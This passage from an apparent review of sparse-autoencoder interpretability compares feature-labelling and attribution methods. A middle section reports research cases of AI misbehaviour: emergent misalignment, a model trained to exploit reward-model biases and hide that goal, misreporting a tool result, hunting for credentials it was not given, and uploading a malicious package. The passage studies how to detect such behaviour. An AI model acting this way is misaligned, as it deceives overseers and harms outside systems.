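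Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, separate these roles using the model's weights, without running any text through it:

input match = eᵢ · (the model's input direction for a token)

output match = dᵢ · (the model's output direction for a token)

Here eᵢ is the feature's row in the encoder and dᵢ is its direction in the decoder. A strong input match means the token tends to activate the feature, and a strong output match means the feature raises the token's score. Before calculating the output match, they rescale dᵢ as the model's final layer would. They also calculate how the feature affects attention in the next layer, both which tokens a token attends to and how much attention it receives.

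By their criteria, only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "trust". The exact share depends on thresholds they chose by inspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any features in the early layers promote such a group, but more than half of last-layer features do. Many of Llama's early-layer features instead match a coherent group of input tokens.

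Ablation confirmed the predictions. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing a feature with a coherent output changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for matched features without a coherent output. Other features strongly affected where the next layer attends. These tests used the prompt that activated each feature most, so typical effects may be smaller. Still, the results show that a feature labelled "reasoning" from its example texts might mainly direct attention to earlier steps, or only make the word "therefore" more likely.

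One newer labelling method starts from the feature's output direction instead of example texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds this direction to a language model's activations and trains the model to describe it. The best version, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, agreed with existing labels for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set, and smaller models agreed less often. All the models were trained on labels that other systems had written from example texts, so they may have learned those labels' mistakes. Meng and colleagues caution that agreement with existing labels doesn't prove a description correct.

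### Scores that predict an effect and scores that don't

Researchers often choose features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour, as with the reasoning candidates. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why this method can't generally reveal what a feature does. Suppose two numbers in the activation are always equal when the model processes ordinary text, but the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone has no effect. Researchers couldn't discover this by observing the model on more ordinary text.

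In one example, Gemma 2 9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at 34.9% probability. A method based on activity selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

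A wider test covered four pairs of models and SAEs on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. It compared the predictions of a linear probe with those of attribution. When ablating a single feature had any effect, attribution predicted the direction correctly 91% to 97% of the time, and the probe did so 17% to 35% of the time. The probe looks worse than guessing because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it often predicted no change for features that were active earlier.

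Attribution accurately predicted the effects of small changes to a feature. It was mostly still useful when researchers added an amount equal to the feature's highest natural value. When they added five times that amount, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) got much weaker results in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging what each one adds over every possible order of adding them. Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP to score SAE features in GPT-2 small on film reviews, then steered with each feature and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". With a small neural network as the classifier, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations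 of 0.42 to 0.80. But the methods' scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the steering effects, and didn't significantly predict their direction. Agreement among attribution methods about a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on it.

The two studies calculated attribution scores for different outputs, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues used the gradient of the language model's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed explained the predictions of a separate classifier trained on the features, then tested the scores on the language model, which may use those features differently. To explain a decision, the scores need to come from the output that contains it.

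Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had caused the change in sentiment. When they added an opinion clause to a neutral sentence, the attribution scores were quite good at identifying the features whose activity changed (0.79, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the scores were barely better than chance (0.52). An explanation based on such scores could therefore miss the reason for a decision that depended on something being absent, such as the decision to answer a request because nothing in it suggested harm.

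### What the label "reasoning" would have to survive

Suppose a model correctly answers that Jane has 3 stickers left, and an explanation attributes the answer to an active "reasoning" feature. Before accepting the label, a researcher should check that the feature is inactive when the same phrases appear in the account of the break room, and active when the model does the same subtraction in other words or another language. People who haven't seen the feature's examples should write these tests, and the researcher should report how often the feature fails to activate when it should. The definition of reasoning would also have to specify in advance whether planning how to pack china counts.

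The next test is to ablate the feature, leaving the reconstruction error in place. If this answer depended on the feature, the correct answer should become less likely. If the feature represents reasoning, ablating it across many questions should reduce performance more on problems that need several steps than on equally difficult questions that need only recall. It should also reduce performance more than ablating the features for "first" and "I need to" does. If the model still gets the right answer and merely writes those phrases less often, the feature probably represents the phrases.

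If no single feature passes, a group might. The group would need to pass the same tests on problems not used to choose its members, and to have a larger effect than random groups of equally active features. Otherwise the explanation should use a narrower label. For several of the features Ma and colleagues describe in detail, "first-person planning phrases" would be more accurate. That label would describe how the model worded its solution, but not how it arrived at 3.

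## Unwanted behaviour in models whose training history is known

An explanation such as "the model was reasoning" is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what happened inside the model. Researchers can get part of such a record by causing an unwanted behaviour themselves, for example by training a model on bad advice or giving it a hidden goal. They then know why the behaviour changed and can check whether they can trace it to that cause through the model's features. Marks and colleagues did this with a job classifier they had trained to use gender as a shortcut. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have since done it with chatbots, where one planted cause can affect many kinds of answer.

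### Bad car advice and a "toxic persona"

In 2025 Betley and others found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

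The training data clearly caused the change, since fine-tuning on good advice had no such effect. But bad car advice doesn't explain a suggestion to rob a bank. To find the link, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and measured how much each feature's average activity had changed:

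change in feature i = average zᵢ after − average zᵢ before

The researchers kept the 1,000 features that had risen most on average across nine fine-tuned models, then steered the original GPT-4o with each one. Their final list was the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest feature was one that Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several other features relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the "toxic persona" direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters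 who would give it, who also recommend crimes.

Some of the evidence for this doesn't depend on steering. In the main comparison, the change in the "toxic persona" feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although testing with the 44 prompts found no misalignment at that level. When the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for writing insecure code, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

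However, the researchers had planted bad advice, not a persona, so the training record confirms where the behaviour came from but not whether the advice worked through a persona. Two later studies add controls that help test this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, so that features which changed only because of the subject cancel out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effects with those of matched random directions. It argues that this distinguishes a pre-existing cause from a description made afterwards.

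The persona account is also incomplete. Steering with the "toxic persona" feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with the "sarcasm/satire" feature produced factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature. The method compares averages over 44 prompts, so it describes how the model changed but does not yet explain the answer about the bank.

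### Comparing two answers to the same prompt

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, identified two weaknesses in this method, which they had helped to develop. The features whose activity changes most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour, and the method works only if there is a closely related model without the behaviour. Their new method needs a single model that sometimes gives a bad answer and sometimes an acceptable one to the same prompt. For each answer, or completion, they estimate the contribution of feature i at each token of the prompt:

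δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((h − h̄) · dᵢ)

As before, h is the activation and dᵢ the feature's direction. The average activation over many prompts is h̄, and g is the gradient of the loss, the negative logarithm of the completion's probability. The result estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation's component along dᵢ returned to its average. The researchers average this over the tokens of the prompt and subtract one completion's result from the other's:

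Δᵢ = average δᵢ for the bad completion − average δᵢ for the acceptable completion

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-token prompt has a component along dᵢ that is 2 above average. The gradient along dᵢ is −0.4 for the bad completion and +0.1 for the acceptable one, so their contributions are 0.8 and −0.2, and Δᵢ is 1.0. Returning the component to its average should make the bad completion less likely and the acceptable one more likely, dividing the odds of the bad one against the acceptable one by about 2.7.

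A gradient alone finds features that could produce a completion. This formula also requires the feature's component to differ from its average on the prompt, so it comes closer to finding features that did contribute.

Both completions follow the same prompt, so h is the same in both calculations and only the gradient differs. Δᵢ can therefore help explain why the bad completion was as likely as it was. It can't explain why the model produced that completion one time and the acceptable one another time, because that difference resulted from random sampling. The formula also leaves out anything that first arises while the model is writing its answer.

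Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of completions for the first model and 148 for the second. In each case they steered with each of the 100 features with the largest Δᵢ, and GPT-5 graded the results. They compared these features with the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. In both cases, more of the features chosen by Δᵢ could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Many of those chosen for the first model promote words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

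The same feature ranked first in both cases. Adding it to a separate, well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested. The researchers called it "provocative" because it promotes words such as "screaming" and "unacceptable" and because steering with it produces incendiary text. The passages that activate it most are long political arguments, so someone labelling it from those alone might have named it after politics. It is unclear why a feature for incendiary rhetoric should make a model too quick to agree with people. Perhaps it represents excess in general, whether in anger or in approval, but the steering tests don't settle this.

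Like other attributions based on a single gradient, Δᵢ can be inaccurate for large changes. The researchers also averaged over many prompts to reduce noise, so their results explain a type of behaviour better than they explain any single answer. To explain a single answer, someone could calculate Δᵢ for that prompt alone, set the top features to their average values, and sample many new answers to see whether bad answers become less common.

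### Fifty-two invented biases

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the cause of the unwanted behaviour was deliberate and much more specific. Developers often train chatbots using scores from a reward model, a second AI system trained to imitate human judgement. Haiku learned from invented documents that reward models have 52 biases, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. It also began to exploit the other five, which have nothing in common with the 47 except that the documents list them as reward model biases. This is good evidence that Haiku had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers then trained it never to admit this goal.

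Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of them could search a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with the data succeeded and the fourth failed. Finding the small set of documents about reward models was the decisive step, because a team could then read the list of biases or ask the model for it.

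The fastest team found those documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes with an SAE. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one that responded to text about reward-model biases. A simple search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the same prompt found the documents equally well. The SAE may therefore have picked up only that the prompt and the documents both discuss unintended behaviour by AI systems, though Anthropic at first thought it had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding.

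When the starting point was an omelette recipe with chocolate in it, features were more useful than a search for similar text, which returned only other recipes. The features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases, and switching these on and off changed whether chocolate appeared. Anthropic still concludes that the work doesn't establish whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice. When Anthropic researchers later replicated the model, they found a relevant feature but were unsure whether it would have helped an audit team.

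*Diff Mining* (2026) can find planted biases without sparse features by looking for the tokens whose scores fine-tuning has changed. On a model trained to have the 52 biases, its top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language involved in one of them. "AI" also appeared several times, which fits the biases' common theme. The method can reveal what a model has learned to favour, but a list of words doesn't explain how the model came to write one of them in a particular answer.

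### A feature that is active in every conversation

Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs to explain particular answers from the same model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. One feature represents the reward-model biases. In ordinary text, it is active almost only on passages about the invented study that describes these biases. The feature was active on all 100 short questions and statements they tested in the format of a conversation between a human and an assistant. When they removed the format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the 52 biases concerns poems.

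Researchers found five related features, inhibited them as a group, and measured the effect on three conversations. A bias is "directly trained" if the model had practised exploiting it.

| Unwanted addition | Directly trained? | Before | After inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verse about the poem it has just written | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advice to call 9-1-1, after a list of law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
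| Advice to vote, after the same list | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Chocolate as the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

This is strong evidence for claim 3, that the features changed these outputs. The first two results are especially useful because the model had never been trained to produce those behaviours, so habit is an unlikely explanation. The graphs also show how a cause that is always present can have such different effects. In the law school conversation, for example, the bias features combine with law-related features to activate features for reporting emergencies and for voting.

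Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "call 9-1-1" feature activates only when its input exceeds 2.0. The bias features supply 1.5 in every conversation, and features for law supply another 1.5 when the subject is law. The total is 3.0 for a question about law schools and 1.5 for one about soup, so the model gives the advice only for the law question. Without the bias features, the total for the law question would also be 1.5, and the model would not give the advice.

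The two contributions are equal, but the bias features explain only why this model recommends calling 9-1-1 when a normally trained Haiku would not. They are also active in a conversation about soup, so the law features explain why the model makes the recommendation here and not there. A person who asks why the model gave this answer could mean either, so anyone explaining it should state which comparison they are making.

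A feature that is always active also can't be used to detect unwanted behaviour, because it is active in harmless conversations too. This weakens part of the omelette example. If the SAE's bias features behave like the transcoder's, they would have appeared on the list for almost any reply, with or without chocolate. The evidence linking them to the chocolate is the experiment in which switching them off removed it.

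The soup graph shows only a weak route from the bias features to "chocolate". Stronger routes start from features for herbs and other cooking topics, which suggests that the model had also learned a simple habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the subject is food. Inhibiting the bias features still changed the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues did this with negative steering, a stronger intervention than switching the features off. Knowing how the model was trained doesn't tell us how much each route contributed, because the same training produced both.

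### A wrong report with an innocent-looking cause

Developers have also begun to use features to investigate behaviour they hadn't planned. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) described a test in which the model used a software tool to solve a maths problem. The tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491, which was the right answer. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the investigators suspected that the model had meant to deceive.

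The attribution graph pointed to another explanation. An "ends in 92" feature, active on the tool's result, promoted the wrong answer, while an "ends in 91" feature promoted the right one. The "ends in 91" feature had become active while the model was reading the question, so the model had apparently worked out the answer before it used the tool. When it wrote its report, this earlier calculation outweighed the tool's result.

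Deception features were active on the tokens after "491", so they couldn't have caused the model to write that number. Anthropic concludes that the model inserted its own answer without intending to deceive and then registered the discrepancy. Two other methods support the claim that it registered the discrepancy. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe activations in words, described the response at that point as deceptive. And when Opus 4.6 was allowed to write the user's next message, in some runs it asked whether the model was sure.

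A list of active features would have suggested deception here, and the graph corrected that impression by showing where the number came from. But the system card reports no experiment in which the investigators suppressed "ends in 91" to see whether the model would then report 492. The graph also explains why Opus 4.6 chose 491 better than it explains why the model misreported the tool's result. Opus 4.6 could have said that the tool returned 492 but the right answer was 491, and the graph doesn't show why it didn't.

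The same document describes an early version of Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The user wrote that they were drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. A feature for Russia became active on the word "next", before the message mentioned vodka, and the activation oracle also described the text as Russian from that point. These results make it plausible that the model had inferred the user's native language, but without an intervention they don't show that the Russia feature caused the switch.

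Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) used features to examine reckless acts by early versions of the model. In one case, a user asked for a signed change to some code, and the model searched for credentials it had not been given. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, as were features for persisting after failure and trying a different approach. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk.

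Steering experiments suggest that feature labels are not enough to explain a decision. Steering with features for rule-breaking made reckless acts more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, perhaps because these features can also help the model detect that it is about to break a rule. An active "security risk" feature may therefore have made the act more or less likely, and only a test on that transcript could show which.

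### An incident whose cause nobody found

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated, despite much evidence that it was real.

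In the most informative tests, the investigators changed the transcript and ran the model again. They added evidence that the internet was real just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload. The share of runs in which its reasoning acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. The model's own explanation, that it believed everything was simulated, therefore seems to be a poor one.

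To look inside the model, the investigators mainly used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in paragraphs of text, and a method that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word, rather than sparse features. Of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, 44 had activations that the autoencoder described as indicating a real environment. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence of unspoken doubt, partly because the autoencoder's descriptions can be fabricated.

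The investigators also searched the training data for the cause of this biased reasoning but found no definitive one. Milder forms occurred during training but didn't become more common, so training doesn't seem to have directly rewarded them. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, a version of the model trained on more tasks that reward respecting boundaries averaged 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Leaving out such tasks probably contributed to the problem, but this better explains why training failed to remove the behaviour than where it came from.

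### Would it work on causes that nobody planted?

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on GPT-4o's original training text, so they hadn't built its features to detect the effects of bad advice. When they ranked features by how much their activity changed on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts, the "toxic persona" feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading that list might have suspected a problem before seeing a malicious answer. The later attribution method doesn't need an unaltered model for comparison, which makes it easier to use on a released model.

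But the planted cases were easier. Wang and colleagues already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, could detect it with an automated grader, and had prompts that reliably produced it. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so they expected misalignment to be among the largest changes inside the model. A released model goes through far longer and more varied training, which changes many features for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

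Investigators of the hidden-goal model had another advantage: the transcoder's training text included the invented documents about the 52 biases, so it could learn a feature for the very concept they needed. When a problem arises by accident, there might be no text that describes its cause, and the dictionary might then have no feature for it. Anthropic also warns that a real problem, unlike this one, may not trace back to a small set of documents.

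Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that this difference matters. Anthropic had some success tracing reckless behaviour to training data that specifically reinforced it, which is the situation most like a planted cause, but found it difficult to explain the changes through more general mechanisms inside the model.

A harder version of the audit would be more informative. Some of the models should have no planted flaw, to measure how often teams come up with convincing explanations for flaws that don't exist. In others, the cause should be spread over many kinds of training data, with no document that describes it. Teams with and without features should have the same access to the training data, because the only team that failed in the 2025 audit was the one that couldn't see the data.

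## Whether the features belong to the model or to the tool that finds them

Anthropic's transcoder could learn a feature for the 52 biases because its training text described them. The features in any dictionary depend on its training text, its size, its sparsity rule and the random numbers its training starts from. If other choices would have produced other features, an explanation of a decision may describe the dictionary more than the model. Researchers have tested this dependence by randomising one part of the setup at a time.

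### Features in a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers tested whether it could use each description to recognise the words that activate the feature.

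For the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random network as for the trained one, but in the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower. Scores fell nearly to chance in a control where every occurrence of a word got fresh random numbers, so that no word had a consistent representation.

A random network has no learned concepts, but it can preserve the structure of its input. Suppose the activation entering a layer is a sum of a few word directions, x = D z, where z lists the words present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

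W x = (W D) z

The directions have changed, but the same short list z still describes the result, so an SAE can recover z. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in toy tests a few active features could also describe the output of a random MLP.

Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while features in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are weak, but they say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

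An SAE on a random network could still produce a list of active features with accurate labels, even though the network has no sensible reason for its output. Claims 1 and 2, that the label is right and that the feature was active, can therefore both be true when the features reflect only the text and not the network's computation. The features' effects on the output are more informative. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in Gemma 2 9B, SAE features in later layers had more explainable effects, while random features had uninterpretable effects even in late layers.

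### Random directions that score almost as well

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained model and randomises parts of the SAE instead. One baseline fixes every feature's output direction at a random value. Another fixes the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, at random values. A third lets the output directions move during training but keeps each within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random start. The table gives the main scores for Gemma 2 2B.

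| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines are only partly random, since each leaves part of the SAE free to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The results therefore show that a feature can be far from its best direction without lowering these scores much, which makes the scores poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. They don't show that trained features are no better than random ones.

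A second experiment casts more doubt on the features themselves, because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the true features. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the true features.

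When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% of the features and the other designs found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An unusual decision may well depend on a rare feature. However, the number of active features was 20% of the number of dimensions in the artificial data and at most 14% in the Gemma experiments, so features could be easier to recover from real activations.

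### Training the same SAE twice

The most direct test of whether features are arbitrary is to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differ only in their random initialization. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two such SAEs, each with 131,000 features and trained on the same MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features.

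Two small SAEs may learn different features for either of two reasons. The model may use far more features than an SAE can hold, in which case each SAE learns a different selection of real ones and any explanation is incomplete. Or there may be many equally good ways to divide up the same activations, in which case the division used in the explanation is partly arbitrary. Training a much larger SAE would help distinguish these possibilities. If it contained most of the features of both small ones, the first would be more plausible.

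Even with complete access to a network, researchers may be unable to single out one explanation. The function XOR, for example, can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". Both descriptions give the right output on all four possible inputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions like this and listed every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal states under the usual tests.

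This shows that an explanation can pass the standard tests without being the only one that does. It doesn't prove that large models have no unique explanation, since the networks were tiny. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not be necessary if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. That might satisfy an engineer, but "the model refused because of X" normally implies that a rival account without X is wrong.

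### Two accounts of 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer to two paths through its features. One path estimates the size of the total, say between 88 and 97. The other uses the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a last digit of 5, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described three other models quite differently. They found that these models represent a number n mainly through n itself and pairs of periodic components:

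cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The pair for T = 10 places each number on a circle according to its last digit, with 36° between neighbouring digits. A number ending in 6 is at 216° and one ending in 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where numbers ending in 5 are. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles in this way.

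As descriptions of how a model represents numbers, the two accounts are compatible. The pair for T = 10 contains the last digit, and n and the pair for T = 100 contain the rough size. An SAE could also turn the circle into separate features. For example, a feature with the activity

z = ReLU(cos(angle − 216°) − 0.85)

is 0.15 for numbers ending in 6 and zero for all others, because the neighbouring digits only reach cos 36° ≈ 0.81. Ten such features, one for each digit, would describe a circle that takes up only two dimensions.

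The accounts could still disagree about the calculation, because looking up the pair "6 and 9" in a learned table is specific to that pair, while rotating a circle works the same way for every pair. One test would be to switch off the neurons that feed the "6 and 9" feature and try other sums. If the model uses a table, mostly sums such as 36 + 59 should go wrong, whereas a shared rotation should also produce errors with other digits. The two studies used different models, so each account may be correct for its own model. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know why the answer was 95, because both accounts explain it by the last digits and the approximate size.

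### A "giraffe" feature that the model doesn't use

A thought experiment from critics of SAEs makes the same problem more serious. In it, a network draws animals on request. Its early layers convert the request into 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever those numbers describe. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". But the later layers have no concept of a giraffe. If someone set the 50 numbers to suit a unicorn, those layers would draw a unicorn, even if the network had never seen one.

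The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let d₁ and d₂ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "long neck" and "spots", and let the activation for a giraffe be d₁ + d₂. The SAE can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

- with two features, each at 1, for a penalty of 2λ
- with one "giraffe" feature in the direction (d₁ + d₂)/√2, at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ

If the dictionary has room, the "giraffe" feature is cheaper.

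Ablation and swapping might not reveal the mistake. Removing "giraffe" would remove both the neck and the spots, and inserting "elephant" would produce an elephant, much as inserting California produced "Sacramento". The account would fail only when someone changed one property at a time, such as shortening the neck but keeping the spots. This is a reason to give claim 6, about predicting the effects of new changes, more weight than a series of successful swaps.

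Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model, unlike the drawing network, does a vast number of tasks, and each text involves only a few of them. The 50 animal variables would be sparse too, because the model wouldn't use them while conjugating a Latin verb. A dictionary that has to cover every task might also do better with 50 reusable features than with one for each of 1,000 animals. This argument is plausible for small dictionaries but weaker for larger ones. A dictionary of 30 million features has more room for individual animals, and Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries split concepts such as "say during" into narrower ones.

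### Are the neurons already readable?

Disputes about dictionaries would matter less if researchers could read the model's own neurons. In October 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, published Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that they mostly can. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate poles, and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

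The essay attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons that come to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might think the patterns were unrelated. Cammarata also disputes the evidence for superposition in image models. In a well-known example from InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. With ordinary improvements to the network's design, and no change in its size or training data, almost every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret.

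*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) had reached a less favourable conclusion about neurons in the same network. Its SAEs revealed curve detectors that weren't apparent from individual neurons and that filled gaps in the known set.

Cammarata calls the essay informal and the 90% a rough figure from preliminary audits. The figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit tool also made mistakes, sometimes reporting an unrelated job when the neuron was predicting "boat" as the next word.

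*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more formal companion study, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only a few of its many MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. This comparison is easy because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. Near misses, such as passages about other shipwrecks for the *Titanic* neuron, would test the descriptions better. In a harder test, activity simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching neurons off.

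In a reply on LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objected that these results depend on the texts examined, and asked for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is a fair request because people most want explanations when a model behaves unexpectedly, and Haiku's transcoder failed to explain its refusal of the scrambled request for harmful software.

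Another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the model that Goodfire tested, the share was 12% when all active neurons were ranked together, including those in an MLP that Goodfire had left untouched. The post doesn't test the claim that 90% have one main job, which is the subject of a planned follow-up.

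### What readable neurons would change

An explanation built from neurons would have no reconstruction error and wouldn't depend on a dictionary's size or random initialization. This would largely remove the difficulties with claims 5 and 7, at least for the MLPs, as long as the explanation didn't omit too many neurons for the sake of readability.

Polysemantic neurons may also be less of an obstacle to explaining one decision than to describing the whole model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes "John" on two unrelated subjects, a password cracker called John the Ripper and the question of who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect on both subjects, and the prompt shows which one is relevant. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once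 about 1% of the time or less. An automated description of when the "John" neuron is active didn't mention "John", so labels based on inputs can mislead for neurons as they do for sparse features.

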